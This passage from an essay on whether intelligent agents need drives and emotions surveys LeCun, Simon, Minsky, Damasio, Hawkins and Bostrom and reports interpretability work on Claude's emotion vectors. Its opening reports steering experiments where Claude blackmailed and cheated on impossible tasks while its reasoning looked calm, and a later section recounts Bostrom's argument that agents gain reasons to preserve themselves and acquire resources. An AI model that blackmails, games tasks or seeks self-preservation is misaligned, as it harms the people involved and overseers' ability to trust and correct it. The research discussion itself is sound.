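| Blackmail, one scenario | 0.05 | 22% | 72% | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| Cheating, one task | 0.05 | 30% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Cheating, seven tasks | 0.1 | – | about 70% | about 5% | about 10% | about 65% |

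These effects are large for such small amounts of steering. In the cheating task, steering towards "desperate" left no clear trace in Claude's writing, and its reasoning looked calm and methodical while it cheated. Steering it away from "calm", however, led it to write outbursts in capital letters.

Among the other vectors, "happy" and "sad" both made blackmail less common, so the vectors did not act like points on a scale from bad to good. A little "angry" made blackmail more common, but a lot led Claude to tell the whole company about the affair, which left it without leverage. Weakening "nervous" also led to more blackmail, and Claude then expressed fewer moral doubts. This is some evidence that a state related to fear can restrain a model. It also fits the appraisal theorists' view better than a theory in which fear is just a low value.

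Nicole Rust, in The Transmitter, thinks that Claude's equivalents of emotion help it solve problems, though sometimes with drawbacks. In her example, the "desperate" vector became active when Claude noticed how much of its computing budget it had used on a programming job, and Claude then decided to be efficient. She also hopes that models will help researchers work out what emotions do, just as models without an innate grammar have led some linguists to rethink language.

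I would not put much weight on that example, because noticing the budget could have caused both the activity and the decision.

The steering experiments measured preferences, cheating, blackmail and flattery, but did not measure success at ordinary work. To show that the vectors make Claude more capable, researchers would have to suppress them during ordinary tasks and count how many Claude still finished.

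The states are also short-lived. The vectors mostly track whichever emotion matters for the next few words. When Claude writes a story, they track the character's emotions, and they may return to those of Claude's own role afterwards. The researchers tried to train a detector for a speaker's lasting emotional state. It passed its first tests but picked out passages with little emotional content when applied to ordinary documents.

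Claude can look back at earlier text, so it may not need a lasting state to behave consistently. Still, Goldenberg and Gross expect fear to reorganise processing until the episode ends, and nobody has shown that these vectors have that effect. The same vectors represent the emotions of Claude, the user and invented characters. *Functional Emotion Without Character* therefore treats the results as evidence of emotion concepts, not of complete artificial emotions.

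### Rewards or human descriptions?

These states also appear in a model that has only learned to predict text, so they don't seem to come from a critic trained by rewards. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude with its base model, the version before later training. The emotion vectors responded similarly in both, with a correlation of 0.83 for neutral prompts and 0.67 for emotionally difficult ones. The later training made "brooding" and "gloomy" more active and "playful" and "enthusiastic" less active, but it doesn't seem to have created the vectors.

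Value neurons also seem to exist before reward training. Xu and colleagues compared the top 1% of value neurons in a base model with those in two reward-trained versions of it. In each comparison, the two sets shared about 28% of their combined neurons, versus the 0.5% expected by chance.

A language model could learn a rough critic, meaning a predictor of success, from text alone. People often write about attempts that succeed or fail, and keeping track of how well an attempt is going makes it easier to predict how a story or a proof will continue. The critic would forecast success by the standards of the people in the text.

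Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, tested what rewards add to language models. They trained models to move through a maze, using emoji chosen to have no emotional associations. Reaching a ruler brought a reward, reaching a card index brought a punishment, and reaching a receipt brought neither. They then extracted one vector for moves that led to reward and another for moves that led to punishment.

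The two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions. The punishment vector was aligned with negative emotions and made words about failure and impossibility more likely. Steering with it in tasks unrelated to the maze made the models describe themselves more negatively, go back over their work more and refuse more requests. Swapping the emoji didn't change these results.

The vectors had the same effects in models that had never seen the maze. According to *How's it going*, Han's summary of the work, the vectors also tracked whether a model's answers to mathematics questions were right. Han and colleagues conclude that the rewards used a scale from good to bad that the models already had. The effects largely persisted when the models learned the maze from examples instead of rewards, so reward may not be essential.

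Most likely, the emotions came from human text, and later training connected them to the model's own successes and failures. The lecture slides *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* similarly attribute such states more to learning to play a character than to reward training.

Other findings could be explained by either reward prediction or imitation. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* cites work in which the model Gemma 3 acted more and more distressed as users kept rejecting its answers. This behavior might come from a critic that predicts rewards, or from imitating a frustrated person. *AI Wellbeing* reports that separate measures of what is good or bad for a model agree better in larger models. Larger models should be better at both imitating people and predicting rewards, so this result doesn't show which explanation is right.

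A better experiment would reward a model for doing things humans fear and penalize it for doing things they don't. Researchers could train it in a simulated world where jumping off cliffs earns points and picking flowers ends the run. If the "afraid" vector came to respond to flowers instead of cliffs, it would be tracking the model's own expected reward, as LeCun's critic does. If it still responded only to cliffs, it would be tracking human descriptions. The emoji maze was only half of this experiment, because its symbols had no emotional meaning for training to override.

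A more ambitious test would train a model on text without emotion, reward it for completing dangerous tasks, and look for something that works like fear. Finding it would strongly support LeCun's view that emotions follow from an agent's parts. But removing emotion from text is very hard. Barenholtz took a collection of online comments and removed every one that contained an emotion word or a synonym, yet word vectors could still distinguish 27 emotions almost as well as before. A thorough filter would have to remove much of what people write about their lives, which might make the model less capable for reasons unrelated to emotion.

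### LeCun's reply

LeCun doesn't accept language models as a test of his claim, because he doesn't think they will lead to human-level intelligence. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him calling the industry's bet that they will "complete BS." He added that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcome of their actions.

In October 2026, Yann LeCun said in Seoul that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, where he thinks sequences are predictable, but that most information about the real world is much harder to predict. *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, relayed the remarks from The Korea Herald. He pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, whereas nobody has built a car that can drive itself anywhere.

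He also has an argument from arithmetic, which IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reported in November. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, of about three bytes each. That is nearly all the public text on the internet, and LeCun puts it at roughly 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about 2 megabytes a second through the optic nerves:

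16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. His calculation shows that children get a great deal of data from sight, but not that intelligence depends on it. People who are blind from birth receive almost none of this data and still develop human-level intelligence. His argument also applies only to training on text alone, and developers now train models with rewards as well.

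LeCun and Manyika discuss a more testable objection, that a language model can seem very clever and then produce nonsense when a question differs from those in its training. This objection is hard to reconcile with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, since there was no earlier proof to copy. LeCun could answer that the best systems are no longer pure language models. He describes systems that generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose among them, and notes that a computer can check programs and proofs. That answer is fair and supports his view that a capable system needs some way to score its options, but it doesn't show that the scores have to come from drives.

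The agents that METR tested are a bigger problem for LeCun. An agent that can finish a 27-hour programming job even half the time has to choose a long series of actions without step-by-step instructions. It is hard to see how it could do this without some idea of what its changes will do. But an agent writing software can run the program, read the error message and undo the change, so it can manage with fairly poor predictions. LeCun's doubts about language models are much more convincing for tasks like carrying a pan of hot oil, where a robot can't undo a spill.

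LeCun could also say, as he might of robot planners, that these agents aren't autonomous because people give them their goals. Alpöge guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). But METR's agents choose their own steps towards the goals they are given, which is a good deal of autonomy. Whether they are also capable of fear in LeCun's sense depends on whether a rough internal forecast of failure, learned largely from human writing, counts.

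## Arguments over whether general intelligence requires drives and emotions

We can't determine what every generally intelligent agent must have from particular cases such as language models, driving agents and patients with brain damage. We have to reason about designs that nobody has built, as psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers have done since the 1960s.

### Simon: deadlines and interruption

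In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser complained that computer programs had no emotions and pursued one motive at a time, unlike people. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, responded in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967) with a theory of what emotion does:

1. A mind can attend to only a few things at a time.
2. It has many needs, and some of them come with deadlines it can't predict.
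3. If it always finished one job before starting the next, it would miss some of those deadlines.
4. It therefore needs a process that keeps watch for urgent needs and can stop whatever else is going on.
5. Emotion is this interruption process.

Deadlines matter more than the number of goals. Simon thinks a mind can handle many goals without emotion by putting them in a queue or giving each a share of its time. One action can also serve several goals without emotion, as when a gentleman satisfies his hunger in a dinner jacket, with a knife and fork and beef he has paid for. An animal that gets hungry a day before it would starve, and needs three hours to find food, can finish what it is doing first. If a hawk appears overhead, the animal has to respond immediately.

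The first four steps are convincing for any agent that acts in a world it can't pause. A planner could manage without a separate process to watch for danger if it checked its surroundings often enough. If it checks every *c* seconds and needs *a* seconds to act, it can deal with any danger that gives at least *c* + *a* seconds of warning. A robot that checks every 2 seconds and takes half a second to step aside may be too slow for a car one second away, while one that checks every 0.2 seconds has time. But the planner must still be able to drop its plan, so it has an interruption process in Simon's sense. Extra processors would let it watch and think at the same time, but it still couldn't use its legs to carry a tray across a room and jump out of the way at once.

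The fifth step is much weaker. Simon's argument shows that some agents need interruption to function, but not that the interruption has to be emotional. One of his own examples is EPAM, a program that memorised syllables and broke off its studying when the next one appeared. Few people would call that an emotion, and a laptop also interrupts what it is doing when someone presses a key. Simon set aside bodily arousal and feeling, which he thought followed from the interruption, and wrote that his subject was human behaviour, not the capabilities of computers.

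The neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa has made a similar case for emotional robots. If your car breaks down in the desert, urgency makes you look for a quick fix, whereas a calm AI might waste time on a proper repair. Conscious Entities' *Getting Emotional*, a blog post in reply, objects that one can recognise urgency calmly and that panic might make the fix harder to find. That seems right, but the calm driver still has to stop planning the proper repair, so the example supports the need for a way to interrupt plans, even if that doesn't require emotion.

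Simon also predicted that practice would make interruptions rarer. A novice cyclist has to keep breaking off a conversation to look at the road, but with practice can ride and talk at the same time. An agent with general intelligence has to cope with unfamiliar tasks, so it would probably need interruption more than a specialist does, though the need would shrink in each kind of situation as it learned.

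### Sloman: emotion as a by-product

Aaron Sloman accepted much of this. *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing* (Beaudoin and Sloman, 1991) lists Simon's paper and Sloman's own work as sources of the same basic assumptions about motives. That work includes a 1981 paper in which Sloman and Croucher traced emotions to motives that disturb one another.

Sloman (1990) condensed the argument in *Emotions*, a message to an online discussion group. Because an intelligent agent has limited resources and many changing motives in a world it mostly can't predict, it needs mechanisms that are "incidentally" capable of producing emotional states. Simon treats the interruption itself as the emotion and considers it useful, whereas Sloman considers the mechanism useful and treats emotion as a state the mechanism can get into, whether or not that helps.

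In other writings, Sloman compares this to a computer that is running too many programs and can end up spending nearly all its time moving them in and out of memory, which engineers call thrashing. Any computer that shares limited memory in this way can start thrashing, even though no one designed it to and it doesn't need to thrash to work. Similarly, a grieving person who is trying to work may keep thinking about the loss, although nothing can be done about it.

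A better design might not prevent such states altogether. To judge carefully whether a new concern deserves attention, an agent has to think about it, which uses up the attention it was trying to protect. A quick filter is less accurate and will sometimes let through a useless worry. But this doesn't show that the worries must be frequent or last long enough to count as emotions. An agent with few motives and plenty of computing power might hardly ever have them. The argument therefore supports a weak form of the by-product view, in which such agents could have emotional states but needn't have them often or benefit from them.

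Sloman thought that feeling an emotion would require further mechanisms for self-monitoring, and that nausea or being startled would require a body or a simulation of one. But he thought an almost disembodied intelligence with the right design could be excited about an expected mathematical discovery and disappointed when it didn't happen. The "desperate" state that made Claude cheat on impossible tasks looks a little like this kind of disturbance, though it probably came from the human text Claude learned from rather than from a conflict among Claude's own motives.

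### Minsky: emotions as ways to think

In *Emotion*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*, Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, asked whether machines could be intelligent without emotions, rather than the usual question of whether intelligent machines could have them. He suspected that they could not be. He argued that any goal that lasts long enough will conflict with others, so a long project needs some protection from competing interests. In his example, a person who is getting sleepy while working on a problem imagines a rival, Professor Challenger, and the resulting anger keeps them working. Minsky also noted that "machinelike" can mean either indifferent to everything or devoted to a single cause, and that both sound stupid.

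Minsky (2005), in *The Emotion Machine*, developed this into a broader theory. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. No single way of thinking solves every kind of problem.
2. A mind can't use all its ways of thinking at once, because they would interfere with one another.
3. It therefore has to recognise what kind of trouble it is in and switch to a suitable way of thinking.
4. Emotional states are large switches of this kind, which turn some mental resources on and others off.

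In Minsky's theory, an emotion changes the whole system. Anger, for instance, makes a person react faster and more forcefully while suppressing caution, empathy and careful planning. Such a change fits Goldenberg and Gross's definition of emotion better than a forecast of harm does.

The first three premises are plausible for any general agent with limited resources. But Minsky's own list of useful switches includes "If a problem seems familiar, try reasoning by analogy", which isn't emotional. He regarded emotions as varieties of thought, which makes the conclusion partly true by definition. The argument shows only that switching is useful, and a machine could have different switches from ours. Fear prepares an animal to run or hide, whereas a program about to do something risky might do better to save a copy of its files and slow down.

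Minsky also suggested another explanation for Elliot, the patient who could spend a whole day deciding how to sort documents. Surgery may have damaged the parts of his brain that detect trouble and trigger a switch to another way of thinking. Minsky called these parts "Critics", although they recognise types of problem and don't predict reward. Elliot's trouble with decisions would then have reduced his emotions, whereas Damasio thought that weak emotions had spoiled his decisions. We can't tell from Elliot's case alone who is right, but if Minsky is, his case is evidence that people need to notice when they are stuck, and only indirect evidence that they need emotions.

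### Damasio and Solms: feelings and the body

Simon and Minsky assume that an agent has goals. Damasio's more general argument is about where those goals come from. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) object that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. They argue that an agent in an unpredictable world should have an overall goal of its own, self-preservation. In animals, feelings express how well the body is preserving itself. Man and Damasio propose machines with vulnerable bodies, which might similarly come to care about what they do.

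"Care" has two meanings in this argument. If caring means ranking some outcomes above others and acting accordingly, any program with an objective cares. If it means that outcomes are good or bad *for the agent*, self-preservation is a natural starting point, but it isn't obvious that intelligence requires caring in this sense. A doctor can be good at saving lives when her own is not at stake, and language models have become expert programmers without having a body to maintain.

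Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, offer some evidence that a kind of vulnerability helps. They built neural networks whose ability to learn depended on what they were classifying, so that handwritten digits, for example, could raise or lower a network's learning rate. These networks adapted better when the relation between images and labels changed, for instance when a shape once labeled 3 was now labeled 7. The advantage was largest when the changes came fastest. But an engineer can also make a learning rate respond directly to change, as in the model of the snake game, where surprises made people learn faster. The vulnerable networks would have to beat that simpler design to show that need itself matters.

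The neuropsychologist Mark Solms makes a stronger claim about feeling in *The Hidden Spring* (2021). He argues that an animal has to decide which need comes first because its needs differ in kind, so that no amount of water makes up for a lack of sleep. In a familiar situation it can rely on reflexes and habits, but in an unfamiliar one it has to judge from moment to moment whether things are getting better or worse. In his account, it judges this by how it feels, because moving away from what it needs feels bad and moving towards it feels good. Solms locates the source of these feelings in the brainstem, and points out that children born with almost no cortex still show pleasure and distress.

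An agent can also set these priorities with arithmetic, though, which as far as anyone knows involves no feeling. Keramati and Gutkin's formula combines several needs into one number, the drive. With n = 4 and m = 2, an animal that is 40 units short of water and 10 short of food has a drive equal to the square root of 40⁴ + 10⁴, or about 1,603. Eating until it is full lowers the drive by 3, while drinking until it has enough water lowers it by 1,503. Food can't make up for water here, even though the formula has only one total.

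Solms could reply that feeling is what this kind of regulation is like from the inside, not an extra part. If so, a machine that regulated its needs in the right way would feel as a consequence of its design, and nothing would have to be added to make it feel. The argument shows that an agent with several vital needs must be able to rank them. Whether it must also feel them depends on a theory of consciousness. A program that only proves theorems may not have any vital needs to rank.

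### Hawkins: a model with no goals

Jeff Hawkins, an engineer and neuroscientist who co-founded the research company Numenta, defends nearly the opposite view in *A Thousand Brains* (2021). He thinks intelligence is the ability to learn a model of the world, and that the neocortex, the large outer part of the mammalian brain, does this by repeating one basic method many times. Hunger, fear and aggression come from older parts of the brain. A model doesn't include goals, just as a general can plan a war with the same map that a merchant uses to plan a trade route. So engineers could copy how the neocortex learns and leave out the older drives.

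Hawkins says that an intelligent machine needs goals and that they won't appear unless its designers supply them. His view resembles LeCun's in that LeCun's world model is also neutral until the cost module scores its predictions. They disagree mainly about which innate standards a machine should have and whether to call the results emotions.

Hawkins's argument is weakest where it cleanly separates learning from wanting. An animal has to choose where to look and what to try, and what it learns depends on those choices. Byrnes's view that an agent may need curiosity to work at all directly challenges this separation. Language models are a partial answer to the challenge, because they learn a great deal by predicting text that someone else has collected. A robot that gathers its own experience can't avoid the choices so easily. But curiosity is enough to meet this objection, so the objection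 doesn't show that general intelligence needs hunger or fear.

### Bostrom: almost any goal

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and he argues that this skill doesn't determine which ends an agent has. The standard example is a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The word "almost" allows for exceptions, such as a goal too complicated for a simple mind to represent.

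Some philosophers object to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis because they think a sufficiently intelligent agent would recognise what is really worth doing and then want to do it. Bostrom can accept that such an agent would be wiser in some sense. His thesis holds for intelligence as he defines it, as long as an agent without that insight could predict and plan extremely well.

A more practical objection is that an agent rewarded only for finished paperclips might need curiosity to start learning, like the agent searching a hundred rooms for a single reward. But the thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it allows for some goals being harder to learn from than others.

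If Bostrom is right, intelligence doesn't require human-like drives. But his thesis doesn't contradict LeCun's main claim, because the paperclip machine has a goal and could have a critic. If a fire started in its factory, the critic would predict a large loss of paperclips before any had melted, and LeCun would call that prediction fear. Things that frighten people would frighten the machine only if they affected paperclip production.

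Bostrom also argues that most final goals, like that of Byrnes's solar-cell designer, give an agent reasons to stay in operation and acquire resources. This conflicts with Hawkins's view that a machine won't try to preserve itself unless somebody builds in the motive. It is also a problem for Man and Damasio, because it would imply that self-preservation doesn't have to be an agent's basic goal. The paperclip machine would protect itself only to make paperclips, and would sacrifice itself if that produced more of them.

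### Objectives and drives

These writers agree more than their conclusions suggest. An agent that chooses its own actions needs a standard for choosing them, as the argument from autonomy holds. Hawkins wants designers to provide that standard, and Bostrom assumes his agents have one. Even Conscious Entities, which doubts that robots need emotions, concedes that pure reason gives us no reason to act.

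The post then suggests that a few simple drives would be enough, such as avoiding pain and staying on good terms with others. One reader asked in the comments what a drive is if not an emotion. A chess program shows the difference, which is easy to miss in people. Its built-in objective is to win, and this defines which final positions are good. Having that objective doesn't mean the program anticipates a loss, let alone that it gets flustered when one is near.

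An agent also needs human-like drives only if its job or circumstances require them. A robot that works alone in a mine needs to avoid damage but does not need to want company. A robot nurse might need something like concern for its patients, but it would not need hunger, unless a low-battery warning counts as a form of hunger.

### Is "fear" only a new name?

If an autonomous agent needs only an objective and a forecast of failure, a sceptic can say that LeCun has just relabelled an ordinary value estimate as fear. AI researchers have long worried about such labels. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott mocked colleagues who named part of their program UNDERSTAND and then assumed that it understood. He advised them to give it a name like G0034 and see whether anyone could still tell what it was supposed to be.

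We can do this with the robot and the wet tiles by calling its forecast of 10 "G0034". Someone who studied the robot would find that G0034 rises before harm, depends on past harm and turns the robot away from places where harm is likely, and they might well compare it to fear. But they might equally compare it to a road toll, because they would also find that the robot goes on perceiving, remembering and planning exactly as before, and that a larger bonus for reaching the table cancels the effect.

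LeCun has a reasonable defence for calling a forecast of harm "fear". Scientists often discover that a familiar thing is something more basic, as when physicists identified heat in a gas with the motion of its molecules. This was more than a new name, because the motion explained why hot gases expand and why heat spreads. Similarly, calling the forecast "fear" is justified to the extent that it explains what fear does. It explains avoidance quite well, including avoidance of things that have never hurt the agent but that its world model connects with harm. It doesn't explain why a frightened person can't concentrate on a book, or why they are still shaking after the danger has passed.

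The objection refutes the claim that a forecast of harm *is* fear, but not the claim that it is an important part of fear. It also doesn't change what engineers have to build, because an agent that needs to foresee harm needs this part whether or not it is called fear.

### What a planner could do without

What is missing from the forecast can be divided into several parts, and an artificial planner might need some of them more than others.

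| Part of fear | What it does for an animal | When a planner could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipation of harm | Starts avoidance before injury | When it can undo mistakes cheaply, or simulate everything that matters |
| Interruption | Allows escape in time | When nothing is urgent |
| Narrowed attention | Frees a limited mind to deal with the threat | When it has enough computing power for the threat and its other work |
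| Bodily preparation | Readies the heart and muscles for effort | When it has no body, or its motors are always ready |
| Feeling | Disputed | Perhaps always |

Anticipating harm is the hardest ability for an agent to do without. A program that can restore yesterday's files can learn from its accidents, but a robot on a cliff path can't learn from a fall that destroys it. In principle, the robot could avoid the edge without a learned critic by simulating the fall each time, but this would be a slower way of anticipating harm.

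Interruption and narrowed attention often occur together in people, but they can occur separately. A data centre could use spare processors to respond to a threat while its other work continued. A small robot with one processor would have to pause some of its work. If it had a second to avoid a falling shelf, it should probably stop planning later tasks, but only until the threat passed. Fear that lingers after a near miss might help an animal if predators tend to return, and an artificial agent could get the same benefit by temporarily raising its estimate of the danger.

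The need for bodily preparation depends most on the kind of machine. A racing heart gets oxygen to muscles that may soon need it, and a walking robot might similarly charge a capacitor or shift its weight before a jump. Without such preparation, the robot might react too late. But a system that writes software has nothing to prepare in this way, so the lack of bodily preparation can't make it worse at writing software.

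The argument that ability requires fear is weakest for the feeling itself. Simon and Minsky explain useful changes in thinking, and their theories allow each of these changes to occur without experience. Someone who thinks feeling is needed could argue that no physical system can make all these changes without feeling them. That may be true, but then feeling comes with the design, as Solms believes. A test of ability could not settle the question, because two agents with the same internal states doing the same work would perform equally well even if only one of them felt anything.
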